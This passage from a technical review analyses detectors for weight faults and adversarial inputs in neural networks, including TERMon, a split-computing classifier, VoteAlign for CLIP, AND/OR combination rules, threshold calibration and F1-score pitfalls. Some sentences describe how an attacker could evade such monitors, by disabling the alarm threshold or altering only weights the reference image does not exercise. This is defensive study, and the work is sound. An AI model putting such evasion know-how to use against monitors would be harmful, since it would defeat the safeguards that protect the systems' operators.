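**Faults that disappear.** Premise 2 is false for transient faults. Suppose radiation flips a bit in a processor register while the network runs on a camera frame. The Σ-detector raises a correct alarm, but by the time the network runs on the reference image, the error is gone and all 1,000 outputs match. The system then dismisses the alarm and may act on a wrong answer.

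Repeating the suspicious computation itself would avoid this problem. Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026), in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, applied this approach to language model training, where a hardware error can corrupt an update to the weights. They injected intermittent faults, which come and go with conditions such as temperature, into the matrix multiplications of models with 60 million to 1.3 billion parameters. A lightweight detector looked for suspicious updates, and after each alarm the system recomputed the latest training step. This limited the damage from the faults, and a false alarm in such a system requires repeating only one step.

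For an image classifier, the equivalent would be a second run on the same camera frame. If a transient fault corrupted the first run, the outputs would differ. But a persistent fault would produce the same wrong outputs twice, so this recheck would miss exactly the faults that the Δ-detector is meant to find. A system could do both rechecks after each Σ alarm and report a fault if either showed a mismatch. This would add about 3.2 percent to the running time on AlexNet and would still produce no false alarms, since both comparisons are exact.

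**Faults that the reference image doesn't reveal.** Köylü and colleagues stated the persistence condition but did not discuss premise 3. It can fail because many units in a network output zero for any given image. If a unit outputs zero for the reference image, changing a weight that multiplies its output has no effect, however large the change. The same weight may matter a great deal for the next camera frame.

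Luo, Li and colleagues (2019), in *On Functional Test Generation for Deep Neural Network IPs*, measured what share of a network's parameters a single image activates. An image activates a parameter if a small change in that parameter would noticeably change the network's output. They wanted to let buyers of a sealed, pre-trained network check it for tampering by running a few test images with known outputs. On average, one training image activated 46 percent of the parameters in a network for handwritten digits and 36 percent in a network for small colour photographs. Images of random noise activated only 12 to 13 percent.

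Using more test images detects more parameter changes. Luo and colleagues first picked training images that activated as many new parameters as possible, then generated artificial images for the parameters that remained. Ten images chosen this way detected 80 to 89 percent of the parameter changes they tried, which included two kinds of attack and random noise, and fifty detected 95 to 98 percent. Each extra reference image requires another inference, so using ten of them after every Σ alarm would add 16 percent to AlexNet's running time.

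Tests of the arithmetic hardware have a similar limit. *Periodic Online Testing for Sparse Systolic Tensor Arrays* (2025) describes a self-test for AI accelerators that combines four stored test inputs with the weights the network is loading at the time. After the first layer of ResNet50, the test had exposed 88.7 percent of the possible permanent faults in the circuit. That share rose quickly over the next two layers but could not reach 100 percent, because the weights don't exercise every part of the circuit.

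**Alarms about adversarial inputs.** An adversarial input leaves the weights intact, so the reference outputs match and the recheck dismisses every correct alarm. Adding the Δ-detector to the older decision tree would lower the false-alarm rate from 17 percent to zero, but it would also lower the detection rate from 90 percent to zero. A second run on the camera image would not help, because the intact network would repeat its mistake. The combined scheme is therefore not a useful fix for the false alarms of the detector that Köylü and colleagues compared it with. This doesn't contradict their claim, because they excluded adversarial inputs from their threat model.

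### The algebra of AND and OR rules

Most second detectors are less exact than the Δ-detector and raise some false alarms of their own. For any two detectors A and B, the false-alarm rate under an AND rule is

$$F_{\text{AND}} = F_A \times F_{B|A},$$

where *F<sub>A</sub>* is A's false-alarm rate and *F<sub>B|A</sub>* is the share of A's false alarms that B also raises. A false alarm disappears if only one detector raises it and survives if both do. B's overall false-alarm rate is therefore less important than its behaviour on the particular clean inferences that A flags.

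For the Δ-detector, *F<sub>B|A</sub>* is zero. If somebody corrupted the saved outputs, it would rise to one, because every recheck would find a mismatch and confirm the Σ-detector's false alarm. If detectors A and B err independently, *F<sub>B|A</sub>* equals B's ordinary false-alarm rate, and the combined false-alarm rate is the product of the two detectors' rates. If B flags every clean inference that A flags, the AND rule removes none of A's false alarms. This happens when the Σ-detector runs twice on the same image, because an intact network produces the same activation rates both times.

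Detection follows the same formula, with *D* for the detection rates. If only the separate rates are known, the joint rate must lie within these limits:

$$\max(0,\; D_A + D_B - 1) \;\le\; D_{\text{AND}} \;\le\; \min(D_A, D_B).$$

The upper limit holds because both detectors must fire. For the lower limit, suppose B misses 10 percent of attacks and A catches all of those. The AND rule's detection rate is then 10 percentage points below A's, and it cannot be any lower.

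An OR rule raises an alarm if either detector fires. Its rates are the sums of the separate rates minus the overlap, which would otherwise count twice:

$$F_{\text{OR}} = F_A + F_B - F_{\text{AND}}, \qquad D_{\text{OR}} = D_A + D_B - D_{\text{AND}}.$$

As an example, take two detectors that each have a detection rate of 90 percent and a false-alarm rate of 4 percent.

| Overlap between the detectors' alarms | False alarms, AND | Detection, AND | False alarms, OR | Detection, OR |
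|---|---|---|---|---|
| As small as possible | 0% | 80% | 8% | 100% |
| Independent | 0.16% | 81% | 7.84% | 99% |
| Complete | 4% | 90% | 4% | 90% |

Two detectors can overlap to different degrees on clean and attacked inferences. Under an AND rule, the best pair would catch the same attacks but share no false alarms, giving 90 percent detection with no false alarms. The worst pair would share all their false alarms and as few detections as possible, giving 80 percent detection at 4 percent false alarms, which is worse than either detector alone.

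Designers often assume that two detectors' errors are independent because they know only each detector's own rates. *Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making* notes that this is common in medicine too, where manufacturers typically don't report how the errors of different tests are related. The assumption can be badly wrong. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* (Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024) examined patients who twice took a test for blood in the stool, a possible sign of bowel cancer. Among 1,299 people without cancer, 129 tested positive the first time and 111 the second time. If the errors were independent, about 11 people would have tested positive both times, but 63 did. Requiring two positive results would therefore have cut the first test's false positives by about half, rather than the more than 90 percent expected under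 independence.

The correlation between the two results in people without cancer was 0.479, on a scale where 0 means independence and 1 means complete agreement. With the same correlation, the AND rule in the table would have a false-alarm rate of 2.0 percent instead of 0.16 percent.

### What the limits imply for the Delft scheme

The limits on joint detection show how much of the Delft claim follows from the separate tests. With ten persistent faults on AlexNet, the Δ-detector caught every case, so the combination should keep the Σ-detector's full detection rate of 19.8 percent. With five faults, the Σ-detector caught 14.2 percent of cases and the Δ-detector 99.4 percent, so the claim is almost exactly right, since the joint rate must lie between 13.6 and 14.2 percent.

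With one fault, the rates are 3.6 and 66 percent. They add up to less than 100 percent, so the combination could detect anywhere from none to 3.6 percent of the faults. If the two detections were independent, it would detect 2.4 percent. The true figure may be higher, since a change large enough to disturb the activation rates for one image will often affect another image too. For VGG and GoogLeNet, the combination would also lose few detections at most with five or ten faults, but could detect none with one.

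These calculations treat the Δ-detector's results as averages over 1,000 possible reference images. A deployed system would use one fixed image, which could reveal more or fewer faults than the average. To measure the joint rate directly, the team could have injected each fault, run the Σ-detector on a camera image and the Δ-detector on the fixed reference, and counted the cases where both fired.

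### Resetting the thresholds

Adding an AND rule without changing the thresholds lowers both the false-alarm rate and the detection rate, much as raising one detector's threshold does. Daugman showed in *Combining Multiple Biometrics* that the result can be worse than using the better test alone. In his example, two independent tests check users' identities. The weaker test wrongly accepts 1 in 100 impostors and wrongly rejects 1 in 100 genuine users, and for the stronger test both rates are 1 in 1,000. With 100,000 impostors and 100,000 genuine users, the stronger test alone makes 200 errors. If users must pass both tests, the system wrongly accepts only one impostor but wrongly rejects 1,099 genuine users, for a total of 1,100 errors, 5.5 times as many. An OR rule gives the same total with the two kinds of error reversed.

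The remedy is to adjust the thresholds for the combination. In the example of two detectors with 90 percent detection and 4 percent false alarms, a designer could lower both thresholds until each detector has a 20 percent false-alarm rate. If the detectors are independent, the AND rule brings the joint false-alarm rate back to 4 percent. With bell-curve scores, each detector would then catch 98.6 percent of attacks and the pair would catch 97 percent, which is 7 percentage points more than a single detector catches at the same false-alarm rate. This gain comes from the detectors' independence, and two detectors with identical alarms would gain nothing.

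### Attackers who need to escape only one detector

An AND rule helps an adaptive attacker, who can prevent the alarm by evading either detector. Under an OR rule, the attacker must evade both at once.

In the Delft scheme, the Σ-detector is the easier target because the recheck never runs without a Σ alarm. Köylü and colleagues pointed out that an attacker could raise the stored number of warnings needed for an alarm above the number of layers, so that the Σ-detector could never fire. In the combined scheme, that change would also disable the Δ-detector, which would keep working if it ran regular reference checks instead of running only after a Σ alarm. They recommended storing the detector's settings in hardened memory.

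An attacker who knows the reference image could also change only weights that have no effect on that image. In the networks Luo and colleagues tested, more than half of the parameters had no effect on a typical training image. This attack requires precise control over which weights change, and the Delft team assumed that a Rowhammer attacker has very little. Keeping the reference image secret, or switching between several, would make the attack harder even for someone with full control over the memory.

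## Monitors that watch for both weight faults and adversarial inputs

Köylü and colleagues built their detectors only for weight faults. In 2026, two groups tested monitors against both hardware faults and adversarial inputs. TERMon, a small circuit configured using only clean inferences, reliably catches harmful weight faults but misses most adversarial inputs. A classifier from the Politecnico di Torino, trained on examples of both threats, recognises nearly all the faults and attacks in its test set, but in its recommended configuration it also flags 4.42 percent of clean inferences.

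### Trusted ranges for eight features

*TERMon* (Sateesan and Dushku, 2026) is meant for devices such as satellites and remote sensors, where reloading a damaged network takes a lot of resources. It is meant to raise an alarm only when a fault changes how the network behaves, not whenever a bit in its memory changes.

TERMon reduces each inference to eight numbers. The first two are the mean and standard deviation of the input values. The next two are the mean activation of the first convolutional layer and the share of that layer's outputs that are zero. The fifth is the largest activation in the first dense layer, where an enormous weight is likely to show up. The last three measure the network's confidence using the probability of the top-ranked category, its margin over the second-ranked category, and the entropy of the probabilities, which is high when they are spread over many categories.

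For each category, the designers record the range of each feature over clean inferences where the network outputs that category. If the network outputs "cat", TERMon flags the inference if any of the eight features is outside its range for "cat".

The ranges are set by a limit α on the false-alarm rate, here 1 percent. With *d* features, each range runs from the α/(2*d*) quantile of the clean values to the 1 − α/(2*d*) quantile. For eight features, 0.0625 percent of clean values lie beyond each end, or 0.125 percent per feature. Together the features flag at most 1 percent of the calibration images, and fewer if some images fall outside several ranges. Adding a feature widens all the ranges, whereas adding a layer to the Σ-detector brought more false alarms.

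On 8,000 new clean images, the false-alarm rate was 1.03 percent, or about 82 images. The limits rest on little data. The 50,000 calibration images provide about 5,000 per category, so only about three images lie beyond each limit.

In hardware, the check takes two clock cycles once the features are available and uses about 7 percent of the logic cells of a small programmable chip. The circuit compares each feature with 20 stored thresholds, the lower and upper limits for ten categories. An earlier version with equally spaced thresholds had to round the limits outward. With these wider ranges, detection of one fault that cut accuracy by 49.6 percentage points fell from 66.6 to 2.0 percent of inferences.

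### Results for weight faults

The tests used a small network with about 0.6 million parameters that classifies CIFAR-10 photographs with 84.0 percent accuracy. Sateesan and Dushku flipped random bits in its weights and saved the network after a total of 1, 10, 50, 100, 200 and 500 flips. They did this three times, which gave 18 corrupted models, and then repeated the procedure with 8-bit instead of 32-bit floating-point weights. They ran each model on the same 8,000 test images.

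Eight of the 18 models with 32-bit weights kept their accuracy, and TERMon flagged 1.0 to 1.1 percent of their inferences, the same as for the uncorrupted network. The other ten lost 49.6 to 73.7 percentage points of accuracy, and TERMon flagged 66.5 to 100 percent of their inferences, with a mean of 88.1 percent.

TERMon's flag rate closely follows the loss in accuracy. Suppose a fault reduces the network to guessing on a share *s* of images and doesn't affect the rest. With ten categories, guessing is right 10 percent of the time, so accuracy falls by 74*s* points. A loss of 49.6 points corresponds to *s* = 67 percent, and TERMon flagged 66.6 percent of that model's inferences. For the model that lost 61.8 points, the formula gives 84 percent, and TERMon flagged 81 percent. TERMon therefore seems to flag nearly every inference that these faults disrupt.

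But the faults in the 18 models are not independent, because a damaging flip usually remains in every later model of the same series. The ten harmful models have only five distinct levels of damage. None of the 32-bit models lost between 0.1 and 49.6 points, so the experiment doesn't show how TERMon responds to a fault that causes, say, a 5-point loss.

TERMon did even better in the 8-bit test, where it flagged every inference from the five harmful models out of 18. This was a weaker test, though, because in each of the five a flip had turned a weight into NaN ("not a number"), the code for an invalid value. A circuit that looked only for NaN would have done as well. Sateesan and Dushku also tried 8-bit and 4-bit integer weights, but 500 random flips hardly affected accuracy, which left too few harmful cases to test.

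### Results for adversarial and unfamiliar inputs

Sateesan and Dushku attacked 4,000 images with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) and with ten steps of projected gradient descent (PGD), changing each pixel value by at most 8/255 of its range. They counted only the attacks that changed the network's prediction, 3,233 for FGSM and 3,339 for PGD. They also tested unfamiliar inputs that belong to none of the network's ten categories, such as photographs of house numbers from the SVHN dataset.

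The table compares TERMon with a Mahalanobis detector that uses the same eight features. The Mahalanobis detector measures how far the features jointly lie from their clean averages, accounting for their usual spread and correlation. Both detectors operate at a false-alarm rate of about 1 percent.

| Inferences | Flagged by TERMon | Flagged by the Mahalanobis detector |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1.03% | 1% |
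| Harmful weight fault with the lowest flag rate | 66.5% | 66.4% |
| House numbers | 13.6% | 4.9% |
| Successful PGD attacks | 16.1% | 2.5% |
| Successful FGSM attacks | 1.3% | about 1% |

TERMon flags FGSM images barely more often than clean ones. Its better result for PGD comes from having separate ranges for each category. With one set for all categories, its rate for PGD was only 4.1 percent. When an attack makes the network classify a dog as a cat, the ranges for cats apply, and features that are normal for a dog can be unusual for a cat.

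House numbers are hard to separate from clean photographs because some clean photographs also confuse the network, producing low confidence and high entropy. Entropy alone separates the two groups with an area under the ROC curve of 0.836, but it detects only 2.8 percent of house numbers at 1 percent false alarms. If the entropy scores of both groups followed normal distributions with equal variance, the same area would give about 17 percent detection. The threshold for 1 percent false alarms falls among the most confusing clean photographs, where the two groups overlap most.

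### Why more features did not help

Sateesan and Dushku then gave the Mahalanobis detector up to 232 features by adding the mean activation of every channel in the three convolutional layers. Its detection rate for house numbers rose only from 4.9 to 5.4 percent. With 128 features from the last convolutional layer, the detector caught 1.3 percent of inferences under severe weight faults, compared with 66.4 percent with the original eight features.

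Adding features can make a single abnormal feature harder to detect, because the alarm threshold must allow for random variation in all of them. If the features are independent and follow bell curves, the squared Mahalanobis distance of a clean inference is a sum of *d* squared standardized deviations and averages *d*. For 8 features, the threshold for 1 percent false alarms is 20.1. If the other seven features contribute their average of 7, the abnormal feature must deviate by √13.1, or about 3.6 standard deviations, to reach the threshold. For 232 features, the threshold is about 285 and the others contribute 231, so the abnormal feature must deviate by about 7.3 standard deviations.

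Separate range checks lose much less. Under the same assumptions, the limit for each feature is 3.2 standard deviations with 8 features and 4.1 with 232. The difference showed in tests on artificially degraded photographs. When contrast was severely reduced, a check on the input's standard deviation alone detected 82.4 percent of images, TERMon detected 76.2 percent, and the eight-feature Mahalanobis detector detected only 27.6 percent. TERMon detected few of the images degraded by noise, blur or compression, which spread their effects over several features.

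The additional features in the 232-feature experiment may still contain useful information. TERMon's range check had already outperformed the Mahalanobis detector on house numbers with the original eight features, so range checks on the larger set might do better. The results show that a more complex rule doesn't make up for the limits of the original eight.

Sateesan and Dushku say explicitly that they do not claim adversarial robustness for TERMon, and their experiments leave few other explanations for the misses. The encoding was not the cause, because the hardware gave the same decision as the exact range check on every inference. Changing the decision rule did not help either. They also note that attackers who know how a detector works have repeatedly bypassed published designs. Their own attacks were not designed to evade TERMon, so an adaptive attacker would probably do better.

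### Combining flags over time

With a false-alarm rate of 1.03 percent, a monitor on a camera running at 30 frames per second would flag about 1,100 clean frames an hour. TERMon therefore raises an alarm only if it flags at least two of the last three inferences. This resembles an AND rule, but it combines one detector's results over several inferences rather than the results of two detectors on the same inference.

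Suppose TERMon flags each inference independently with probability *p*. Exactly two flags can occur in three ways, each with probability *p*²(1 − *p*), and three flags occur with probability *p*³. The probability of an alarm in a given window of three is therefore

$$P = 3p^2(1-p) + p^3.$$

For a healthy network, *p* = 0.0103 gives 0.00032, or about 0.03 percent. For the harmful fault with the lowest flag rate, *p* = 0.665 gives 74 percent, and the chance of an alarm within twelve inferences is at least 99 percent. For any rule that requires *k* flags among *n* inferences, the formula is

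$$P = \sum_{i=k}^{n} \binom{n}{i} p^i (1-p)^{n-i}.$$

When *p* is small, the result is roughly proportional to *p<sup>k</sup>*, so each additional required flag cuts false alarms sharply. Because windows overlap, one pair of flags can set off two. If only the start of each alarm is counted, the two-of-three rule gives one false alarm per 4,800 clean inferences, or about 22 an hour on the camera.

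Sateesan and Dushku also calculated how a four-of-six rule would perform. It would start a false alarm once in 9.2 million clean inferences, or about 85 hours of video. Within twelve inferences, it would have a 93.6 percent chance of detecting the fault with the lowest flag rate. By these calculations, the stricter rule lowers the chance of detection by about six percentage points and makes false alarms about 1,900 times rarer.

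Combining flags helps only when the fault or attack lasts for more than one frame. If a single adversarial frame is flagged, the two-of-three rule still needs a second flag from one of the four nearest clean frames, which happens about 4 percent of the time. Even a detector that flagged every adversarial input would therefore raise an alarm for only that share of isolated attacks. TERMon flags 16.1 percent of PGD inputs, so it would raise an alarm for 0.7 percent of isolated PGD attacks. A system that has to respond to isolated attacks must act on individual flags and accept their false-alarm rate.

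The cause must also raise the flag rate well above the clean rate. If a camera fault made every input as unusual as the house-number images, the monitor would flag 13.6 percent of inferences, 13 times the clean rate. Under the two-of-three rule, 5 percent of windows would raise an alarm, 160 times the alarm rate on clean inputs. For consecutive FGSM images, the rule would increase the ratio to the clean rate only from 1.3 to 1.6.

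### Consecutive video frames are not independent

All these alarm rates are calculated as if flags were independent of one another. Tests on CIFAR-10 could not check this, because its photographs are unrelated. In a video, an odd shadow that triggers a flag in one frame will probably trigger another in the next. If all the frames in a window were identical, the rule would leave the 1.03 percent rate unchanged. Sateesan and Dushku therefore call for tests on clean inferences in their natural order.

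In medical video, errors can be strongly correlated from frame to frame. *A prospective comparison of two computer aided detection systems* (Chung, Lee and colleagues, 2024) tested programs that mark polyps during colonoscopy. One program wrongly marked 3.5 percent of 90,144 polyp-free frames, or about 3,150 frames in 50 minutes. If those errors had been independent, they would have formed about 3,000 separate false alarms, nearly all a single frame long. Chung and colleagues counted 164, with an average of 19 frames each. They counted repeated markings of the same object once, which lowers the number somewhat, but 142 of the 164 lasted longer than a tenth of a second, or at least four frames at 30 frames a second. Unless the marking flickered, those 142 alarms would pass both the two-of-three and the four-of-six rule.

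If TERMon's false alarms on the camera clumped as the polyp program's did, its 1,100 flagged frames an hour would form about 58 episodes. About 50 of these an hour would pass the four-of-six rule, compared with the calculated rate of one every 85 hours. The polyp program is a different kind of detector, so this only illustrates how far off the calculated rate could be.

The same assumption affects detection. Twelve frames at 30 frames a second cover 0.4 seconds of nearly the same scene. The harmful fault with the lowest flag rate goes unflagged on about a third of images. If the scene is one of those, all twelve frames may go unflagged, with no alarm until the scene changes.

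Longer windows reduce clumped false alarms too, but slowly. In *Real-time detection of colon polyps during colonoscopy using deep learning*, widening the window from 13 to 29 frames cut the average number of false alarms per video from 19 to 9, but lost the detection of one of 45 polyps. The longer window raised an alarm only when more than 15 frames were positive. If each clean frame had an independent 8.3 percent chance of being positive (the false-positive rate with the shorter window), fewer than one in a billion clean windows would raise an alarm.

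*TRIM* (Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati, 2026) trains a small network to combine activation statistics from four laser scans, taken half a second apart, and predict when a car's object detector misses something. At 95 percent detection, combining scans lowered the false-alarm rate only from 81.8 percent to 75.9 percent compared with using single scans. A difficult street scene stays difficult for several seconds, so further scans add little new information.

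Some detectors produce mostly brief false alarms, and persistence rules work well for these. *A Multi-Task Deep Learning Framework for Real-Time Intelligent Video Surveillance* (2026) attributes most of a drop in false fire alarms, from 52 to 4 percent, to such a rule. According to the review *The Role of Computational Models in the Detection of Colorectal Carcinoma*, Brand and colleagues found in 2022 that most false alarms from a commercial polyp detector lasted one or two frames. A six-frame minimum removed 85.54 percent of them, but the detector began to miss polyps, especially flat ones, when the minimum exceeded three frames.

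The false-alarm rate of a rule that combines flags over time therefore has to be measured. *Simulation and Real-World Evaluation of Attack Detection Schemes* (2018) describes a practical method for control systems, where successive errors are also correlated. The designer simulates long stretches without an attack at many thresholds, records the false-alarm rate at each, and uses the results to pick a threshold. For TERMon, many hours of ordinary video would take the place of the simulation. A designer could also use flags from frames several seconds apart, since a persistent weight fault would still be present in the later frames. Six frames taken five seconds apart span 25 seconds, during which the scenery changes if the car is moving but not if it is parked.

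### A classifier for split computing

The Turin classifier is designed for split computing, in which a small device runs a network's first layers (the head) and sends their output, called a feature map, to a server that runs the rest (the tail). A hardware fault in the device and an adversarial input both distort this feature map, but the operator should test the device after a fault and reject the input after an attack. Esposito, Magliano and colleagues (2026) therefore trained a small neural network on the server to label each feature map as clean, faulty or adversarial (*AI-Based Detection and Classification of Adversarial and Fault-Induced Threats in Split Computing*).

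They used ResNet-50 and 2,500 ImageNet photographs, and compressed the feature maps to 1, 2, 3, 6, 9 or 12 channels. The faults were errors in the head's calculations rather than changed weights, and each corrupted 0.4 to 10 percent of a layer's output values. For the attacks, they assumed an adversary who knows the head completely but can see only the tail's answers. Each attack adjusted a photograph in up to 300 small steps, stopping if the answer changed. They then selected equal numbers of the three kinds of feature map, using 6,000 for training, 750 for validation and 750 for the final test.

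They recommended the three-channel version as the best trade-off, with an F1-score of 97.84 percent and 31.07 percent more operations than the unmonitored network. Its results on the test set were:

| True condition | Labelled clean | Labelled faulty | Labelled adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 95.58% | 0% | 4.42% |
| Faulty | 1.27% | 96.69% | 2.04% |
| Adversarial | 2.01% | 0.03% | 97.96% |

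If either warning label counts as an alarm, the detection rate is 98.7 percent for faults and 98.0 percent for attacks. The false-alarm rate is 4.42 percent, but this is based on 11 of 249 clean maps, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 2 to 8 percent. All 11 received the adversarial label. No clean map received the faulty label in any of the six versions, so a false alarm would lead the operator to reject a good input but not to test a healthy device.

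The nine-channel version flagged only one clean map, a false-alarm rate of 0.40 percent. It detected 96.0 percent of attacks and increased the number of operations by 34.32 percent instead of 31.07. The twelve-channel version had the highest F1-score, 98.65 percent, and flagged 0.80 percent of clean maps. At least one of its other figures must be a misprint, because the printed results for adversarial maps add up to only 91 percent.

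### What an F1-score leaves out

The F1-score combines precision with the detection rate, which machine-learning papers usually call recall. *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models* (2025) defines it as the harmonic mean of the two:

$$F_1 = 2 \times \frac{\text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}.$$

The F1-score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. It stays close to the lower of the two, so a detector needs both to be high to score well. With three labels, testers usually compute an F1-score for each label and average them. Applied to the printed confusion matrix, this method gives 96.8 percent, about one percentage point below the reported 97.84 percent.

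The F1-score depends on the base rate because precision does. The next table applies the rates of the three-channel and nine-channel versions to streams with different proportions of clean and adversarial inputs.

| Share of attacked inferences | Precision, 3 channels | F1, 3 channels | Precision, 9 channels | F1, 9 channels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 95.7% | 96.8% | 99.6% | 97.8% |
| 1 in 100 | 18.3% | 30.8% | 70.8% | 81.5% |
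| 1 in 10,000 | 0.22% | 0.44% | 2.3% | 4.6% |

On the balanced test set, where half the inputs are attacks, the two versions are only one point apart. When one input in 100 is an attack, more than four-fifths of the three-channel version's alarms are false, while most of the nine-channel version's alarms are correct. An operator who expects few attacks would therefore do better with nine channels.

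A useless detector can get a respectable score on a balanced test set. If half the maps are corrupted and a detector flags every map, its precision is 50 percent and its recall 100 percent, for an F1-score of 66.67 percent. Esposito and colleagues compared their classifier with an older fault detector, which scored exactly 66.67 percent in three of the six configurations and may well have flagged every map in those three.

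*Cross-Domain Generalization Failure in Lightweight Intrusion Detection Models for IIoT Networks* (2026) reports the same drop on real data. On one set of industrial network traffic, the F1-score at the natural mix of attacks was about a quarter of the score on a balanced version. Balancing also changed which of two datasets appeared harder.

A high score on an unbalanced test set can also mislead if it weights each category by its size. *Empirical Evaluation of Machine Learning for Cloud Cryptojacking Detection* (2026) found detectors with a weighted F1-score of about 97 percent, but 57 percent of their alarms were false. The score for normal events, which are easy to recognise, accounted for almost all of the weighted average. The F1-score for attacks alone was 59 percent.

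### Clean data or known attacks

TERMon flags 16 percent of successful PGD attacks and the Turin classifier flags about 98 percent of the attacks it was tested on, but the two detectors perform different tasks. TERMon judges whether an inference is unusual from eight numbers, without any examples of attacks and with its false-alarm rate limited to 1 percent. The Turin classifier uses the whole compressed feature map to distinguish clean maps from distortions like those in its training data, and it has no fixed false-alarm rate. The two evaluations also use different networks, images, faults and attacks.

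Training on attacks lets a detector use differences that are small compared with the normal variation between clean inputs. With three channels, the standard deviation of feature-map values was 0.70 for clean inputs and 0.74 for attacked ones. A range wide enough to accept nearly all clean maps would rarely flag a change this small, but a classifier trained on attacks can learn the pattern that accompanies it.

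That pattern may be specific to one attack procedure. Each step of the Turin attack changes the photograph in the direction that increases the feature map's norm, a measure of its overall size. Attacked maps varied slightly more than clean ones in all six configurations, which is consistent with that increase. Another attack could change the network's answer without increasing the norm, but the test included no such attack.

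Other detectors vary widely in how well they catch unseen attacks. In *Unleashing the Power of Pre-trained Encoders for Universal Adversarial Attack Detection* (2025), a detector trained only on FGSM averaged 99.8 percent accuracy on related gradient attacks, but its F1-score fell to 84 percent on TIPIM, a different kind of attack. *Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026) compares detectors trained on FGSM and PGD. One older method caught 51 percent of Carlini-Wagner attacks, which search for very small changes, and 80 to 90 percent of three other unseen attacks. The paper's own detector caught 98 to 100 percent of all four, with false-alarm rates that work out to 5 to 11 percent.

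The same kind of hardware can support a detector trained on clean data or one trained on known attacks. *BARE-AI* (2026) describes counters inside an AI chip that collect activation statistics for each layer, much as TERMon does, but passes them to a classifier trained on bit-flip attacks. Its detection accuracy was up to 98 percent on vision models and between 74 and 95 percent on language models. Accuracy counts misses and false alarms together, so we can't tell from these figures how many clean inferences it flags.

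Learning only from clean data doesn't guarantee better results against new attacks either. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (2026) tested detectors of malicious network traffic on attack types left out of their training. One trained detector caught only 10 percent of unseen port scans and 4 percent of unseen password-guessing attacks. Another caught 88 percent of unseen botnet traffic in one training run and none in four others. But anomaly detectors, which look for departures from normal traffic, did worse on average at the same false-alarm rate of 1 percent. They miss an unfamiliar attack whenever it leaves the measured features within the normal range, as most of the FGSM images did with TERMon.

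## Two detectors on one image model: which false alarms survive

Jie Wan and Ziqi Yang of Zhejiang University published *VoteAlign* in November 2026. Like the Turin classifier, their method is trained on known attacks, but its threshold is set on clean images and it raises an alarm only if two detectors agree. They tested each detector alone and the two together, so their results show how many false alarms the detectors share.

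### The two branches

VoteAlign is a detector for CLIP, a network that turns both images and text into vectors. To classify a photograph, CLIP picks the category whose description, such as "a photo of a dog", has the vector closest to the image's. The image passes through twelve processing blocks, and VoteAlign takes 768 numbers from each of the fourth, eighth and twelfth blocks, 2,304 in all. CLIP computes these numbers anyway, so the check needs no second inference and adds only 2.6 milliseconds per image.

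The first branch averages the scores of three small models, called heads. Two heads take all 2,304 numbers as input; one is a small neural network and the other computes a weighted sum. The third is a small neural network that takes only the 768 numbers from the last block. Because the heads' scores have different scales, VoteAlign divides each head's score by the interquartile range of its clean scores before averaging.

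The second branch is a linear support vector machine (SVM), a classifier that separates two groups with a flat boundary and leaves as wide a margin between them as it can. Its input is the same 2,304 numbers. Let *S* be the average score, τ its threshold, and *d* the distance from the SVM's boundary, which is positive on the attacked side. VoteAlign raises an alarm when

$$S(x) > \tau \quad \text{and} \quad d(x) > 0.$$

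Wan and Yang trained the heads on 8,000 pairs of photographs, each with a clean version and one altered by PGD. They fitted the SVM to PGD attacks too. The weighted-sum head and the last-block head had extra training on difficult clean images, because the highest clean scores determine the threshold. At the start of each pass through the training data, the procedure selects the 1 percent of clean images that the head currently scores highest. Each combination of such an image and an attacked one then adds a penalty of

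$$\log\left(1 + e^{\,1 + s_{\text{clean}} - s_{\text{attacked}}}\right),$$

where *s* is the head's score. The penalty is 3.05 if the clean image scores two points higher than the attacked one, 1.31 if the scores are equal, and 0.02 if the attacked image leads by five points. Training therefore concentrates on the pairs that are in the wrong order or nearly so.

### Setting a threshold from a limited sample

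If a detector's threshold is set so that 5 percent of the calibration images exceed it, the true false-alarm rate will be above 5 percent about half the time, because the calibration images are a random sample. Tong, Feng and Li (2016) confirmed this on 1,000 simulated datasets in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*. The overshoot can be large. In *Feature Squeezing*, Xu, Evans and Qi (2017) set a threshold that at most 5 percent of about 450 clean ImageNet photographs exceeded, and 8.33 percent of new photographs exceeded it.

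VoteAlign uses a stricter rule from Tong and colleagues. The designer sorts the scores of *n* clean images from lowest to highest and uses the *k*-th as the threshold. Consider the score that exactly a share α of all clean images exceed. The chosen threshold breaks the limit α only if it lies below that score, which requires at least *k* of the *n* calibration images to lie below it. Each image does so with probability 1 − α, so the chance of breaking the limit is a binomial sum. The rule picks the smallest *k* that keeps this chance within a tolerance δ:

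$$k = \min\left\{ r : \sum_{i=r}^{n} \binom{n}{i} (1-\alpha)^i \alpha^{n-i} \le \delta \right\}.$$

With 100 clean images, a limit of 5 percent and a tolerance of 5 percent, setting the threshold at the highest score gives a 0.6 percent chance that the true false-alarm rate is above the limit. The chance is 3.7 percent with the second-highest score and 11.8 percent with the third-highest. The rule therefore sets the threshold at the second-highest score, which leaves one image above it instead of five. The expected false-alarm rate is then only about 2 percent, so the detector misses more attacks than the limit would require. With fewer than 59 images, even the highest score would not satisfy the rule.

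Wan and Yang used 50,000 clean images, a limit of 0.1 percent and a tolerance of 5 percent. The simple method would leave 50 images above the threshold, and the rule leaves 38. A new clean image is equally likely to take any rank among the 50,001, so the expected false-alarm rate is 39 in 50,001, or about 78 per 100,000. With this limit and tolerance, the rule needs at least 2,995 calibration images.

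The rule applies to the average score. The SVM can only remove alarms, so the pair's false-alarm rate can't be higher than the average score's, however the two branches' errors are related.

### VoteAlign against older detectors

The main test used 100,000 new clean photographs and 5,000 photographs attacked with 40 steps of PGD, which changed each pixel value by at most 3/255 of its range. The attack succeeded on 3,066 photographs, meaning that CLIP classified the clean version correctly and the altered version incorrectly. VoteAlign detected all but one of these, a rate of 99.97 percent, and flagged 27 clean photographs.

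The strongest competitor was *TTP* (Li, Pang and colleagues, 2025), which adds a border to the image and compares CLIP's vectors before and after. The border changes the vector of a clean image only slightly but disrupts many attacks, so a large change indicates an attack. TTP detected 95.56 percent of the successful attacks, missing 136, and flagged 89 clean photographs. If one inference in 10,000 were attacked, about 27 percent of VoteAlign's alarms would be correct, compared with 10 percent of TTP's.

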